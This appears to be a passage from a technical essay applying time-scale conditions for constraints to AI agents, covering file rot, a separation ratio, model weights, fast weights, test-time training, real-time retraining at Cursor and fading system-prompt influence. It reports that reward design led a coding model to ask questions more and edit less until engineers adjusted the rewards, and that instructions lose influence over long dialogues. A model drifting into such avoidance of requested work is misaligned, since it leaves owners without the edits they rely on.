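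Flash memory keeps its charge without power, but use can wear it out. *HBFresh* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies a new kind of fast flash for storing model weights. A standard dense model reads every weight once for each token it produces. Each read slightly disturbs neighbouring cells, so after enough reads the software has to rewrite their block, even though the weights have not changed. At the highest specified reading speed, a block rewritten after every million reads would need rewriting about every 12 minutes. Ordinary flash cells of this type can stand about 100,000 rewrites, so they would last about 2.2 years. In the paper's simulations, a typical block could take about four times as many reads before its first page needed rewriting, so blocks could be rewritten less often. In this design, the process that the weights channel damages the material that holds them. The weights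 still meet condition II, because the relevant aspect is the stored numbers, which rewriting preserves.

### Identical files in changed surroundings

A file can stop working even though it hasn't changed. Last week's note in the shop's memory store warns that the tests fail unless somebody starts the test database first. If a colleague then changes the tests so that they start the database themselves, the note is no longer useful, though its text is the same. Programmers call this software rot, or code rot.

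Konrad Hinsen, who writes about scientific computing, described research software as a stack. As *Addressing Research Software Sustainability via Institutes* (2021) summarises it, a project's own scripts sit on tools for a particular field, which sit on general scientific libraries, which sit on compilers and other basic software, with the operating system and hardware at the bottom. The lower layers keep changing, and any change may make the software above it collapse, in the words of *Software Sustainability & High Energy Physics* (2020). *An introduction to Docker for reproducible research* (2014) points out that even updates that fix bugs or add features can alter the results of code that depends on them.

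The software engineer Meir Lehman drew a related distinction in 1980. Some programs have a fixed specification, such as finding the largest number that divides two others, so a correct one stays correct. Others, such as a payroll program, are part of the activity they serve and become steadily less useful unless people keep adapting them. Lehman's point differs from Hinsen's because a new tax law can make a payroll program out of date even if every layer beneath it stays the same. Most of what an agent reads is like the payroll program, because it is about a shop, a set of tests or a customer that will change.

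Files also disappear, usually because somebody moves, replaces or deletes them. *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment* (2024) describes an attempt to download again the source code of every package in past releases of Guix, a system for installing software. For a release one year old, 96.4 per cent of the code was still at its original address, unaltered, and for a release five years old, 91.5 per cent was. These figures don't measure how much of the code would still run.

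An unchanged text is therefore not enough to meet the two conditions. A note makes a difference only where its advice applies, so one has to find out both how long the text lasts and how long it keeps having the same effect. If either period ends before the process does, the note was not a constraint on the whole process.

### Software, hardware and the scales of a brain

All this treats a file as separate from the machine that holds it, a separation that engineers work hard to make possible. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) places the boundary at the instruction set, the list of operations that a type of processor offers. The same program will run on two processors that differ in size, speed and circuitry if both offer the same list.

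Geoffrey Hinton calls such computation immortal. The alternative would be to save energy by using analogue hardware, in which no two components behave quite alike. A system could learn settings that exploit the quirks of its own components, but those settings would be useless in any other machine. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls this mortal computation, because the knowledge dies with the hardware. Another machine could acquire it only by learning to imitate the first one's outputs, which is slow. Digital weights can outlast every chip that has held them, so how long they last depends mainly on whether people keep and look after copies, not on the life of any particular computer.

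Montévil and Mossio mention computers only in a footnote, where they note that a computer's components, unlike the parts of an organism, do not disintegrate when someone takes the machine apart. This is true of processors and disks, but less true of the contents of main memory, which vanish when someone removes the chip. But the chip needs only power and refreshing from the machine, and these would preserve any pattern of bits equally well. The dependence is more specific in a cell. Running a program does not build a processor, whereas the enzymes that read the genes are, as Jaeger points out, themselves products of that reading.

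Milinkovic and Aru go further and argue that brains have no clean boundary between a program and the matter that runs it. One of their examples is a type of neuron that does not fire in pulses, but sums the signals from many pulsing neurons as a smoothly varying voltage. The electrical properties of its membrane are therefore part of the calculation. Milinkovic (2026), in *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*, calls biological computation "scale-inseparable", meaning that changing how a brain physically carries out a computation changes the computation itself. In a digital computer, by contrast, replacing the memory chips with faster ones leaves the output the same.

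"Scale" in this argument refers mainly to levels of organisation, from the channels in a cell's membrane up to the whole brain, rather than to duration. The argument is therefore compatible with closure of constraints, which requires organisms to have separate time scales. A membrane channel can be so closely involved in a brain's activity that no account of the computation could omit it, and still last thousands of times longer than a single signal.

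Researchers in this debate disagree about whether digital systems could be conscious, but they largely agree about how these systems work, which is what matters for the two conditions. Running software can have unintended effects on the hardware. Reading weights wears out flash, and in ordinary memory, opening one row many thousands of times in quick succession can flip bits in neighboring rows. Engineers mostly succeed in suppressing these faults, so one can look for constraints among files and instructions and take the hardware for granted, as a biologist might take gravity for granted. Unlike gravity, though, memory controllers and power supplies need maintenance, and an agent's files depend on this hardware even though an account of the agent's software leaves it out.

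### The separation ratio

How comfortably a constraint outlasts its process is a matter of degree, and a simple ratio can express this:

R = T / τ

Here τ is the time scale of the process, T is the average time the candidate's relevant aspects persist, and R is the separation ratio. For the 20-second circuit of the blood, R would be about 1.6 million even if the pattern of connections between the vessels lasted only a year. For the match in dry grass, R is about 0.003 if the match burns for ten seconds and the fire takes an hour to cross the field.

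Montévil and Mossio do not use the ratio R in their paper. They allow the two conditions to hold approximately if the approximation can be justified, but they give no number. In their example, chemists may treat protons as permanent even if protons disintegrate in the very long run, which no experiment has yet observed. R is astronomically large in that case, so the example does not show whether an R of 5 or 50 is large enough.

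Engineers who design memory make a similar comparison. *Memory as a Temporal Resource* (Jackson, 2026) distinguishes a memory cell's retention, which is how long it can hold a value, from the value's lifetime, which is how long the computation needs it. An intermediate result may be useless after a few hundred clock cycles, whereas weights must last far longer. *GainSight* (2025) calls data short-lived if its lifetime is no longer than the memory device's retention time, and long-lived otherwise. This amounts to a threshold of 1 for the ratio of the two, which works because a retention time is a period over which the manufacturer expects hardly any cells to fail. The same threshold works less well for T, because T is an average and many things fail well before their average age.

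### Why a wide gap lets us treat the slow part as fixed

Mathematicians and physicists have long studied systems with a slow part and a fast part, and their results show why a larger R is better. If the slow part decays steadily with time constant T, then over one period τ of the fast process it changes by a fraction 1 − e^(−1/R), which is close to 1/R when R is large. Treating the slow part as fixed ignores this change, which is 9.5 per cent at R = 10, 1 per cent at R = 100, and 0.1 per cent at R = 1,000.

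Herbert Simon and Albert Ando showed in 1961 that in a broad class of systems, small changes in the slow part do not have large effects on the fast part. They gave the example of a building whose well-insulated rooms are divided into offices by thin partitions. Offices in the same room quickly reach the same temperature. Heat passes between rooms so slowly that over a few minutes one can work out what happens in each room almost as if the others did not exist. Over a day, one needs to follow only the temperature of each room, because the offices within it have long since reached the same temperature.

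In 1952 the Russian mathematician Andrey Tikhonov had proved a general theorem for equations of the form

ε d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *y*),  d*y*/d*t* = *g*(*x*, *y*)

where *x* is fast, *y* is slow, and ε is the ratio of the fast time scale to the slow one, or roughly 1/*R*. If one holds *y* fixed, *x* may settle at some value that depends on *y*. Tikhonov showed that as ε approaches zero, the true solution comes ever closer to one in which *x* has always already settled at the value for the current *y*. For smooth equations the remaining error is roughly proportional to ε, so ten times the separation gives about a tenth of the error. The physicist Hermann Haken later made a similar idea the centre of a theory of self-organisation. In a laser near the point where it starts to shine, the light wave builds up slowly and the atoms adjust to it quickly, so one can describe the whole laser by the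 wave alone. Haken called this the slaving principle.

The theorem has two requirements that software often fails to meet. First, the fast part must settle. Temperatures in a room settle, but an agent's run is a series of choices, and a small early difference in the context may lead the agent to open a different file and reach a different outcome. Second, the slow part must change smoothly, but a file changes only when it is edited, and a single edit may delete a whole sentence.

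Even so, 1/*R* remains useful, but as a probability. If edits that delete a sentence come at random, with an average wait of T, the chance that one falls within a run of length τ is about 1/*R* when R is large. A part that changes in jumps like this leaves most runs unaffected and makes a few completely wrong, whereas a slowly decaying part makes every run slightly wrong.

### A rule in a file that gets rewritten

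Suppose an agent keeps its working rules in a file, and one rule is to ask the owner before deleting customer records. A model occasionally rewrites the file to keep it short. Each rewrite keeps the rule with probability 0.95 (an invented figure), independently of the others. The rule then lasts 1/0.05 = 20 rewrites on average, counting the one that drops it.

If the model rewrites the file once a day, the rule lasts 20 days on average, or 28,800 minutes. For a 30-minute run, R is 28,800/30 = 960. We can calculate the risk directly to see what this means. If the daily rewrite can happen at any time, it will fall during one run in 48, since there are 48 half-hours in a day. One rewrite in 20 drops the rule, so the rule disappears during one run in 48 × 20 = 960.

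Now suppose the agent works for eight hours and the model rewrites the file every 20 minutes. The rule lasts 20 × 20 = 400 minutes on average and the run lasts 480, so R is about 0.83. The probability that the rule survives all 24 rewritings is 0.95²⁴, or 0.29, so in most such runs the agent will finish without it.

| What the rule has to last through | Time between rewritings | Average life of the rule | R | Probability that it survives |
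|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run of 30 minutes | 1 day | 20 days | 960 | 0.999 |
| A run of 8 hours | 20 minutes | 400 minutes | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| A project of 1 year | 1 day | 20 days | 0.05 | less than 1 in 100 million |

The first and last rows describe the same rule in the same file, but it is a constraint only on the half-hour run, not on the year's project. The choice of process also matters within the eight-hour run. A single tool call might take three seconds. On that scale the rule has an R of 8,000, so it counts as a constraint on nearly every call made while it is still in the file. That may be good enough for a rule about how to write dates, but a rule against deleting records without permission has to hold for every call until the end, so the relevant process is the whole run.

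The answer can also differ between clock time and steps. If the provider installs hardware that runs the model twice as fast, the short run takes 15 minutes but the file is still rewritten once a day, so R doubles to 1,920. During the long run, the rewriting might happen every 400 calls instead of every 20 minutes. The run and the intervals between rewritings would then shorten by the same factor, and R would stay at 0.83.

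Changes in the surroundings would shorten the rule's life further. Suppose the owner reorganises the customer records at random times, every 60 days on average, and each reorganisation makes the rule useless. The rates of the two kinds of loss add, so the rule remains effective for 1/(1/20 + 1/60) = 15 days on average, and R for the half-hour run falls from 960 to 720.

### Choosing a threshold

If losses occur at random at a constant rate, the probability of surviving one period τ is e^(−1/*R*). An *R* of 1 gives only 37 per cent, while an *R* of about 20 gives 95 per cent, about 100 gives 99 per cent, and about 1,000 gives 99.9 per cent. None of these values marks where constraints begin, and the choice of which to require depends on how much a failure would matter and how often the process runs. A company that starts a thousand runs a day at an *R* of 1,000 should expect about one run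 a day to lose its rule partway through.

These percentages assume a constant rate of loss, which is often unrealistic. Suppose that half of the rules in a file are so prominent that no rewriting ever drops them, and that each of the others has a 0.90 probability of surviving a rewriting. The average survival rate for the first rewriting is still 0.95. But after 24 rewritings 54 per cent of the rules are left, compared with 29 per cent if all were equally at risk, because most of the vulnerable ones are lost early. The Guix figures look similar. If source code had kept disappearing at the first year's rate, about 83 per cent would have remained after five years, but the actual figure was 91.5. (The two figures come from different releases, so this is only suggestive.) A password that expires after exactly 90 days deviates from a constant rate in the other direction. It is completely reliable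 for 89 days, so an R barely above 1 is enough for a task that starts on the first day. Where possible, it is therefore better to measure how many rules survive a run of the relevant length, and to use R as an estimate when no such measurement exists.

Designers can also remove the need for a wide gap. Jackson proposes that a program should tell the memory system to keep a value until a particular event, such as the end of a request, rather than for a set number of seconds. If the request runs long, the system has to keep renewing the value until the request is complete. A scaffold could do the same with the rule about customer records by copying it when the run starts and keeping that copy unchanged until the run ends, however often the model rewrites the file. T is then at least as long as the run, whether the run takes half an hour or eight hours.

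## Do model weights stay fixed while they channel inference?

The weights look more like a pipe than any other part of the shop's agent does. The numbers representing the text pass through them and come out changed, while the weights stay the same. To check this against the two conditions, we have to name a process. The smallest useful one is a single token step, which takes in the context and produces one new token.

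Condition I requires that the step go differently without the weights. Setting every weight to zero would give every token in the vocabulary the same score, and the selection rule would have to pick at random. Loading the weights of another model of the same design would also change the scores. Few of the billions of weights matter much individually. Providers sometimes round the weights to save memory, and the rounded copy often gives nearly the same scores. The relevant aspect is therefore the overall pattern of the weights, not their exact values.

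Condition II requires that this pattern stay the same during the step. The processor copies the weights from memory into its arithmetic circuits, multiplies the context's numbers by them, and discards the copies. An ordinary token step does not write new values back to the stored weights. Unlike an enzyme, which changes briefly during a reaction, the weights keep the same numerical values throughout the step.

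A run consists of many token steps, so it has a longer time scale than a single step. Montévil and Mossio make the same point about blood, which takes less time to pass through one stretch of a vein than to complete the whole circuit. If a model produces 50 tokens a second, each step takes 20 milliseconds. If the provider serves the same weights for a year, the separation ratio R for one step is about 1.6 billion.

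*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives average times for whole tasks in a set of coding tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. The software company Cursor's agent, using the company's own model Composer 2.5, took 6.7 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.8, took 8.8 minutes at a medium reasoning setting and 17.7 minutes at the highest. If weights last a year, R is about 30,000 for a 17.7-minute task and about 120 for a three-day run. On these figures, ordinary weights are a constraint on both the step and the run.

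### What produces the weights

The weights come from training. A training program gives the model some text, compares the model's scores with the token that actually came next, and works out for each weight whether raising or lowering it slightly would have reduced the error. It then changes all the weights a little in the direction that helps:

W ← W − η∇L

Here W stands for the weights, L is the error, ∇L lists how steeply the error rises with each weight, and η sets the size of the change. For a large model, the program repeats this step over weeks or months. In each repetition, the weights stay fixed while the model computes its scores, and change only afterwards. So the weights are a constraint on each computation of scores, even though they change over the course of training.

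The training program channels the slower process of training, and its text stays the same throughout, so the weights depend on the program in the theory's sense. This dependence is slow because training takes weeks or more, whereas the steps that the weights channel take hundredths of a second.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model is not the product of its own activity and is "not even directly affected by it". That is true of the model in the shop's agent, but less clearly true of a model whose developer trains the next version on records of its runs. Even then, a separate program does the training.

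### Weights that change with every token

Some models contain weights that do change during a run. They come from a simplified form of attention, the part of a model that compares the newest token with the keys of earlier ones and takes in their values. The list of numbers that represents the newest token in this comparison is its query. Ordinary attention rescales the results of these comparisons so that they add up to 1. Linear attention leaves out the rescaling, and its output is then a plain sum, which one can bracket in two ways:

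Σ vᵢ(kᵢᵀq) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q

On the left, the program compares the query q with each key kᵢ, which gives a number, multiplies the value vᵢ by that number, and adds up the results. On the right, it first adds up all the products vᵢkᵢᵀ into one matrix and then multiplies the query by that matrix. The answer is the same, but the right-hand version does not need a list of earlier tokens. It needs only one matrix M of fixed size, which the program updates at each token:

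Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ,  yₜ = Mₜqₜ

The product vkᵀ, called an outer product, is a table in which each entry is one number from v times one number from k. Suppose the first token has the key (1, 0) and the value (3, 5). The matrix then has the rows (3, 0) and (5, 0). A second token with the key (0, 1) and the value (2, 4) changes the rows to (3, 2) and (5, 4). If a later token has the query (1, 0), multiplying the matrix by it gives (3, 5), the first token's value. The query (0, 1) gives (2, 4).

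The matrix M multiplies its input as any weight matrix does, so researchers call its entries fast weights. The matrices that turn each token into a key, a value and a query hold slow weights, which change only during training. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this arrangement in the early 1990s, with a slowly learning network that programs the fast weights of another. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that linear attention is formally equivalent to Schmidhuber's arrangement.

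They also found that its memory fills up. In the example, suppose a third token has the key (1, 0), like the first, and the value (1, 1). Simple addition changes the rows to (4, 2) and (6, 4), and the query (1, 0) now gives (4, 6), the sum of the two values. Schlag and colleagues therefore replaced the addition with an update similar to the delta rule, an old learning rule that corrects errors:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + η(vₜ − Mₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

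This looks up what the matrix already gives for the key and adds only the difference. With η = 1, the rows become (1, 2) and (1, 4). The query (1, 0) now gives (1, 1), so the third value has replaced the first, and the query (0, 1) still gives (2, 4). *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) points out that each update depends on the fast weights already in place, unlike in linear attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in 2025, uses a form of the delta rule in three quarters of its layers.

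Whether fast weights are a constraint depends on how long a stored value lasts. Some designs multiply the whole matrix by a factor slightly below 1 before each addition, so that old values fade. With a factor of 0.99, the time constant is about 100 tokens. R is then about 100 for a single token step and 0.2 for a 500-token reply, so the stored value is a constraint on the choice of the next token but not on the reply as a whole. The model's slow weights stay fixed throughout.

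### Can a context be a change of weights?

In linear attention, the same arithmetic can be described either as a search through earlier text or as the use of weights that the text has changed. In *Learning without training* (2025), Dherin, Munn and colleagues proved a related result for ordinary attention. The result concerns a transformer block, the unit that most language models repeat many times. A block consists of attention followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately.

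Let *a* be the list of numbers that attention passes on for a token when there is no context, and *a*′ the list it passes on when there is one. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W, so with the context it computes W*a*′. Now remove the context and look for a change M to the weights that gives the same result:

(W + M)*a* = W*a*′, which means that M*a* = W(*a*′ − *a*)

As long as *a* is not zero, this matrix solves it:

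M = W(*a*′ − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

The term ‖*a*‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in *a*, which equals *a*ᵀ*a*. When we multiply M by *a*, *a*ᵀ*a* cancels ‖*a*‖² and leaves W(*a*′ − *a*), as required. Everything after this multiplication is the same in both cases, so the block's output is too. M is an outer product, so all its rows are multiples of *a*ᵀ. Such a matrix has rank 1, the lowest possible for a nonzero matrix.

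For example, let W have rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and suppose the context changes *a* = (1, 0) into *a*′ = (1, 3). With the context, the MLP computes W*a*′ = (2, 3). The formula gives an M with rows (0, 0) and (3, 0), so W + M has rows (2, 0) and (3, 1). Multiplying the original *a* by W + M also gives (2, 3).

Most models also add attention's output directly to the MLP's output, which requires a second correction. Dherin and colleagues make it by changing a bias, a list of numbers that the MLP adds at the end. In a ten-layer transformer they trained on simple regression problems, the results with the context matched those with changed weights to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the theory to every position in the text and to later blocks.

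Many current models have no such biases. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, found corrections that work for several model families, including Gemma and Llama. They asked a small Gemma 3 model for a Mars weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot, then removed the text and recomputed the substitute weights for every token. With 32-bit numbers, the model without the text always produced the same token as the model with it. With 16-bit numbers, the tokens matched 87.5 per cent of the time, and a more stable version of the formula raised this to 100 per cent.

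Inputs and outputs alone therefore do not determine a unique line between weights and context. The substitute weights are not unique either. In the example, the second column of M multiplies a zero, so it could contain any numbers. The formula gives the M whose squared entries have the smallest sum. Goldwaser and colleagues add that, in theory, changes to the last layer alone could replace the whole context.

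Condition II, however, concerns what stays the same inside the system. The two descriptions of the block contradict each other about what lasts, unlike the descriptions of a blood vessel as a tube and as cells, so one has to examine the machine. Dherin and colleagues stress that the substitute computation is "never performed on the hardware". Anyone with access to the memory can compare the stored weights before and after a run. Providers also commonly pass many customers' contexts through one copy of the weights at the same time. If one customer's context changed the weights, it would change the other customers' results.

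The substitute description also keeps the division between slow and fast. It leaves the W in W + M fixed and only moves the changing part from the context into M, which differs at every step because it depends on the current token as well as the context.

A single M that worked for every token would be more interesting, and Dherin and colleagues tried to find one. Using one context and a one-layer model, they fitted a single matrix to up to 100 sample tokens. The more samples they used, the closer the results for new tokens came to those with the full context. The match is only approximate, but if someone loaded such a matrix into a model and deleted the context, the weights in memory would actually change, and they could then stay fixed for a whole run.

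### Training during a run

In test-time training, the program writes new weights to memory while the model is in use. It treats the incoming text as training data and takes a small training step after each piece. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) shows that linear attention is a simple case of this. If the error is −(Mk)ᵀv, which is low when the matrix M turns the key k into something like the value v, one training step with learning rate η = 1 adds exactly vkᵀ to M, which is the update linear attention makes.

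Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, apply the idea to the MLPs of an existing model. Each of these MLPs has three weight matrices. Two stay frozen, and the last one changes during the run. The text arrives in chunks. The model processes each chunk with the current version of the last matrix, and the program then updates that matrix:

W ← W + ηVᵀZ

Z contains the matrix's inputs for each token in the chunk, and V contains targets that the program builds from the tokens that followed. The update is a sum of outer products, one per token. If similar inputs occur later, the changed matrix will make the token that came next the first time more likely.

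Feng and colleagues added this to Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion weights, and trained the model further. They report that it performed better with the addition than without it on tasks with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best. With 1,024-token chunks, the matrix stays fixed within each chunk and changes about 125 times over the longest texts. Counted in tokens, R is about 1,000 for a single token step and 0.008 for a whole text of that length.

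These ratios apply only to the functions of the matrix that the updates alter. Each update adds to the matrix without replacing it, so much of what the original training put there may survive all 125 updates. For example, if a run depends only on the model's grammar, the matrix could remain a constraint on the whole run. Checking this would require testing the model's grammar at the beginning and end of a long text.

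Other work varies when the weights are updated. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) also describes updates in chunks, in models with up to 1.3 billion weights trained from scratch. The method was still over 90 per cent accurate at finding a passkey hidden in texts eight times as long as those used in training. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a method that writes the prompt into the fast weights before the model begins its answer. If the fast weights then stay fixed, they constrain the rest of the run even though its first part produced them.

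In such models, the slow weights also determine how the fast weights change. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a training method meant to improve how they do this. During training, the model answers questions about earlier text, and its errors are used to adjust the slow weights so that they form more useful memories in the fast weights. At test time, the fast weights keep changing but the slow weights stay fixed. The slow weights are then a constraint on two processes, the choice of tokens and the production of fast weights.

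### Sorting parts by how often they change

Behrouz and colleagues propose describing every model by how often each of its parts changes. They define a part's frequency as its number of updates per unit of time, where one unit is one update step over one data point. After training, the MLP weights of an ordinary transformer have a frequency of zero. Attention has an infinite frequency because the model computes its result afresh for each token instead of adjusting a stored one.

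They place a "continuum memory system" between these extremes. It is a chain of MLPs whose weights each change after a different number of tokens. As an invented example, suppose three MLPs change every 16, 512 and 16,384 tokens. While the model writes a 1,000-token reply, the fastest changes about 60 times, the middle one about twice, and the slowest probably not at all, so only the slowest is likely to be a constraint on the whole reply.

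The design is meant to let a model learn continuously without losing what it already knows. Behrouz and colleagues compare current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. In their system, when new text overwrites something in a fast MLP, a slower one may still contain it. Slower training also sets the starting values of the faster MLPs, so the lost knowledge can be restored to them.

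Ordering by update frequency resembles the ordering of time scales in closure of constraints, but it leaves out much of what the two conditions require. Weights that never change and have no effect on the output would have a frequency of zero, like the MLP weights, but would fail condition I. Frequency also doesn't measure what each update changes. A matrix that changes by a millionth at every token may keep its relevant aspects for hours, while a matrix updated once a day might lose what a task needs in a single update. The time between updates is therefore only a minimum for how long the relevant aspects last.

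*Nested Learning* also argues that training and use have no clear border, and that training is just learning from a very long context. The theory of constraints partly supports this, since the weights change over months of training but stay fixed during a single reply. In practice, though, training and use differ in an important way. Behrouz and colleagues note that what a model learns through test-time training does not outlast the context it came from. When the shop's agent starts its next run, a model of this kind would begin with the same slow weights as last week.

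### Models retrained every few hours

Changes that last beyond a run come from retraining, which can now be quick. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor retrains its coding model from live use. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint (the saved weights). It turns the users' reactions into rewards and penalties, uses these to update all the weights, and tests whether the updated model has become worse. If the tests go well, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint. One cycle takes about five hours. For Tab, its model for suggesting edits, Cursor has reported needing only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step.

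The changes affect how the model behaves. In comparisons with live users of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. But the model received no penalty for code it did not write, so training increasingly favoured asking a question over making a risky edit. The rate of editing fell until Cursor's engineers noticed and changed the rewards. For an owner who relied on the agent to make edits, one of its relevant aspects would have changed from one checkpoint to the next.

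Evidence from Cursor in 2026 clearly shows that a model in commercial use can have its weights replaced several times a day, but not that the weights change while the model is computing an answer. Cursor calculates each new checkpoint separately and tests it before release, while the old checkpoint keeps its values. The table compares a five-hour interval between replacements with a one-year interval.

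| Process | Time scale | R if the weights serve for a year | R if a new checkpoint arrives every 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token step (assumed speed) | 20 milliseconds | 1.6 billion | 900,000 |
| Average task, Composer 2.5 | 6.7 minutes | 78,000 | 45 |
| Average task, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting | 17.7 minutes | 30,000 | 17 |
| A long run (assumed length) | 3 days | 120 | 0.07 |

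For comparison, the last column applies Cursor's five-hour interval to every task, although Anthropic has not reported retraining Claude Opus 4.8 this way. If tasks start at random times, a new checkpoint would arrive during about one in 45 of the 6.7-minute tasks and one in 17 of the 17.7-minute tasks. During a three-day run, 14 or 15 checkpoints would arrive. Five hours is the shortest interval that Jackson and colleagues report for Composer, so the usual gap may be longer, which would raise R. But they also expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users checking in every few hours or less often, and longer runs would lower R.

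### A new version partway through a run

When a new checkpoint arrives during a run, the provider can let the run finish with the old weights or send its next call to the new ones. Jackson and colleagues do not say which Cursor does. Switching is easy because the model keeps nothing between calls. The scaffold could send the first forty calls to one checkpoint and the rest to another, and the second checkpoint would continue from the same context. The provider would only have to recompute the key-value cache, since keys and values depend on the weights.

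Suppose a second checkpoint replaces the first just after the shop's agent finds the duplicate delivery charge and just before it deletes the code. Each checkpoint's weights stay the same. If engineers divert a river into a second bed, both beds keep their shape, but each channels the water for only part of its course. In the same way, each checkpoint is a constraint on the calls it handles, not on the whole run. Test-time training, by contrast, changes a single model's weights in response to the run's own text, and the changes affect only that run.

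A tendency may still persist through the switch between checkpoints. If both checkpoints are equally likely to ask the owner before deleting customer records, that tendency has stayed the same, much as a population of enzymes keeps its effect while individual molecules are replaced. Testing is needed to find out whether it has. Cursor's pre-release checks are for general losses of quality, and a checkpoint could pass them and still be slightly less likely to ask.

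A model's name does not reliably identify the weights in use. Daily Dose of Data Science dates Cursor's account of retraining Composer 1.5 to March 2026. Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Cursor* that the company had released Composer 2.5, an upgrade of Composer 2, by 19 May. A name may therefore be current for only a few months, and many checkpoints can appear under it in that time. A developer who needs the same weights throughout a run must be able to request an exact checkpoint, and the scaffold must request it at every call. The weights then stay the same for at least the whole run, unless the company withdraws the checkpoint first.

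## Do prompts and context keep their hold during a run?

Requesting the same checkpoint at every call keeps the weights fixed, but the context still grows by one token at every step. In that respect, the context is more like a process than a constraint. However, a new token does not alter the earlier ones, which stay in place and influence the tokens that follow.

Suppose the shop's agent writes a file name in a tool request. A token step produces each token of the name. The scaffold then appends the token to the context, where it stays unchanged while the model takes it as input at every later step. So the token is first a product and then a candidate constraint. At 50 tokens a second, a token from the first minute of a half-hour run lasts about 29 more minutes, so its R for a single step is about 87,000.

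With ratios like that, nearly every token meets condition II, and condition I is the harder test. The agent might open a different file without the file name, but it would very probably act the same without one "the" in an earlier message. A token from the middle of a run can be a constraint only on the rest of the run, because it did not exist during the first half.

Some text leaves the context before the run ends. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) describes a method that keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output and replaces anything older with a short placeholder. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that, with some older Claude models, a new user message removes all the model's earlier reasoning from the context, so that reasoning can constrain the answer it led to but not the answer to the new message.

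### Cached prompts

Entries in the key-value cache change role in the same way, since one step produces them and every later step reads them. Between calls they take up expensive memory, so providers publish how long they keep them. Anthropic's default is five minutes, and customers can pay more for an hour. Each use restarts the five minutes at no extra charge. The count begins when a request starts, so if a reply takes four minutes, the next request has to start within about a minute after the reply ends. For its models from GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI offers a minimum storage time of either 30 minutes or 12 hours. Reading a 30-minute entry keeps it for at least 30 minutes from that read, but reading a 12-hour entry does not restart the 12 hours.

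An agent that calls the model every few seconds can therefore keep a five-minute cache entry from expiring all afternoon. If the agent waits from Friday to Monday for the owner's answer, even a 12-hour entry may be gone. The provider then recomputes the keys and values from the text, which is still there.

A cache entry constrains the speed and cost of a run for as long as the entry lasts, but not the text that the run produces. According to Anthropic, the response is identical with and without caching. The keys and values matter a great deal to the choice of tokens, but it makes no difference whether they are read from storage or freshly computed, so the stored copy fails condition I for the process of choosing tokens. The effect on cost is large. With Claude Opus 5.5, a million input tokens cost $4 to process and $0.20 to read from the cache.

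### The operator's instructions and the run's own text

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions at the start of the context. It comes from the operator, the person or company that set up the agent, and nothing in the run produces it. The scaffold copies it from a file into every call, so it is present throughout the run.

A run also produces text that guides its later steps. Twenty calls into the shop's task, the agent might write that two parts of the code both add the delivery charge. It generates that sentence over many token steps, each influenced by the earlier context, and the sentence then guides its decision to delete one of the two parts. If the sentence is wrong, the agent's own text has misled it. The operator can check the system prompt before the run starts, but nobody can check this text until the agent writes it.

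The owner's request comes from outside, like the system prompt, but the scaffold may not preserve it in the same way. The scaffold that Salle and colleagues used restores the system prompt after each compaction, but it keeps a rule from the user's first message only if the summary repeats it.

### Unchanged words with a fading effect

An instruction can also stay in the context word for word and still gradually lose its effect. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* with pairs of chatbots that talked to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French. For each of eight rounds, the researchers went back, replaced the partner's message with a test question, and had a short program score the answer, for instance by how likely it was to be French. On average over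 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less as the conversation went on. It even began to follow its partner's prompt, which was not in its context and was evident only from the partner's messages.

We can describe this fading in two ways. If the relevant aspect of the instruction is its wording, condition II still holds because the words stay the same, but condition I weakens because the replies differ less and less from what they would be without the instruction. If the relevant aspect is the instruction's share of influence on each step, condition II fails because that share shrinks.

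Attention provides one possible measure of the share. When the model compares the newest token's query with the keys in the context, each token *j* gets a score *s*ⱼ. The rescaling that linear attention leaves out turns these scores into weights that add up to 1:

αⱼ = e^(*s*ⱼ) / Σᵢ e^(*s*ᵢ)

Each token added to the context therefore reduces the weight on the others. If all the scores were equal, an instruction of 50 tokens would have 5 per cent of the weight in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.25 per cent in one of 20,000.

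In practice, the scores differ and the system prompt's share of attention falls unevenly. Li and colleagues tracked this share in one attention head (one of the many such comparisons a model makes in parallel) of the smaller LLaMA2-7B. It stayed nearly flat within each reply but dropped sharply between turns. Equal scores would have produced a steady decline that depended only on the number of tokens. When the researchers raised the model's attention to the system prompt, the model followed the prompt more reliably, which suggests that the share has some causal role.

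### Bans, requirements and the length of the context

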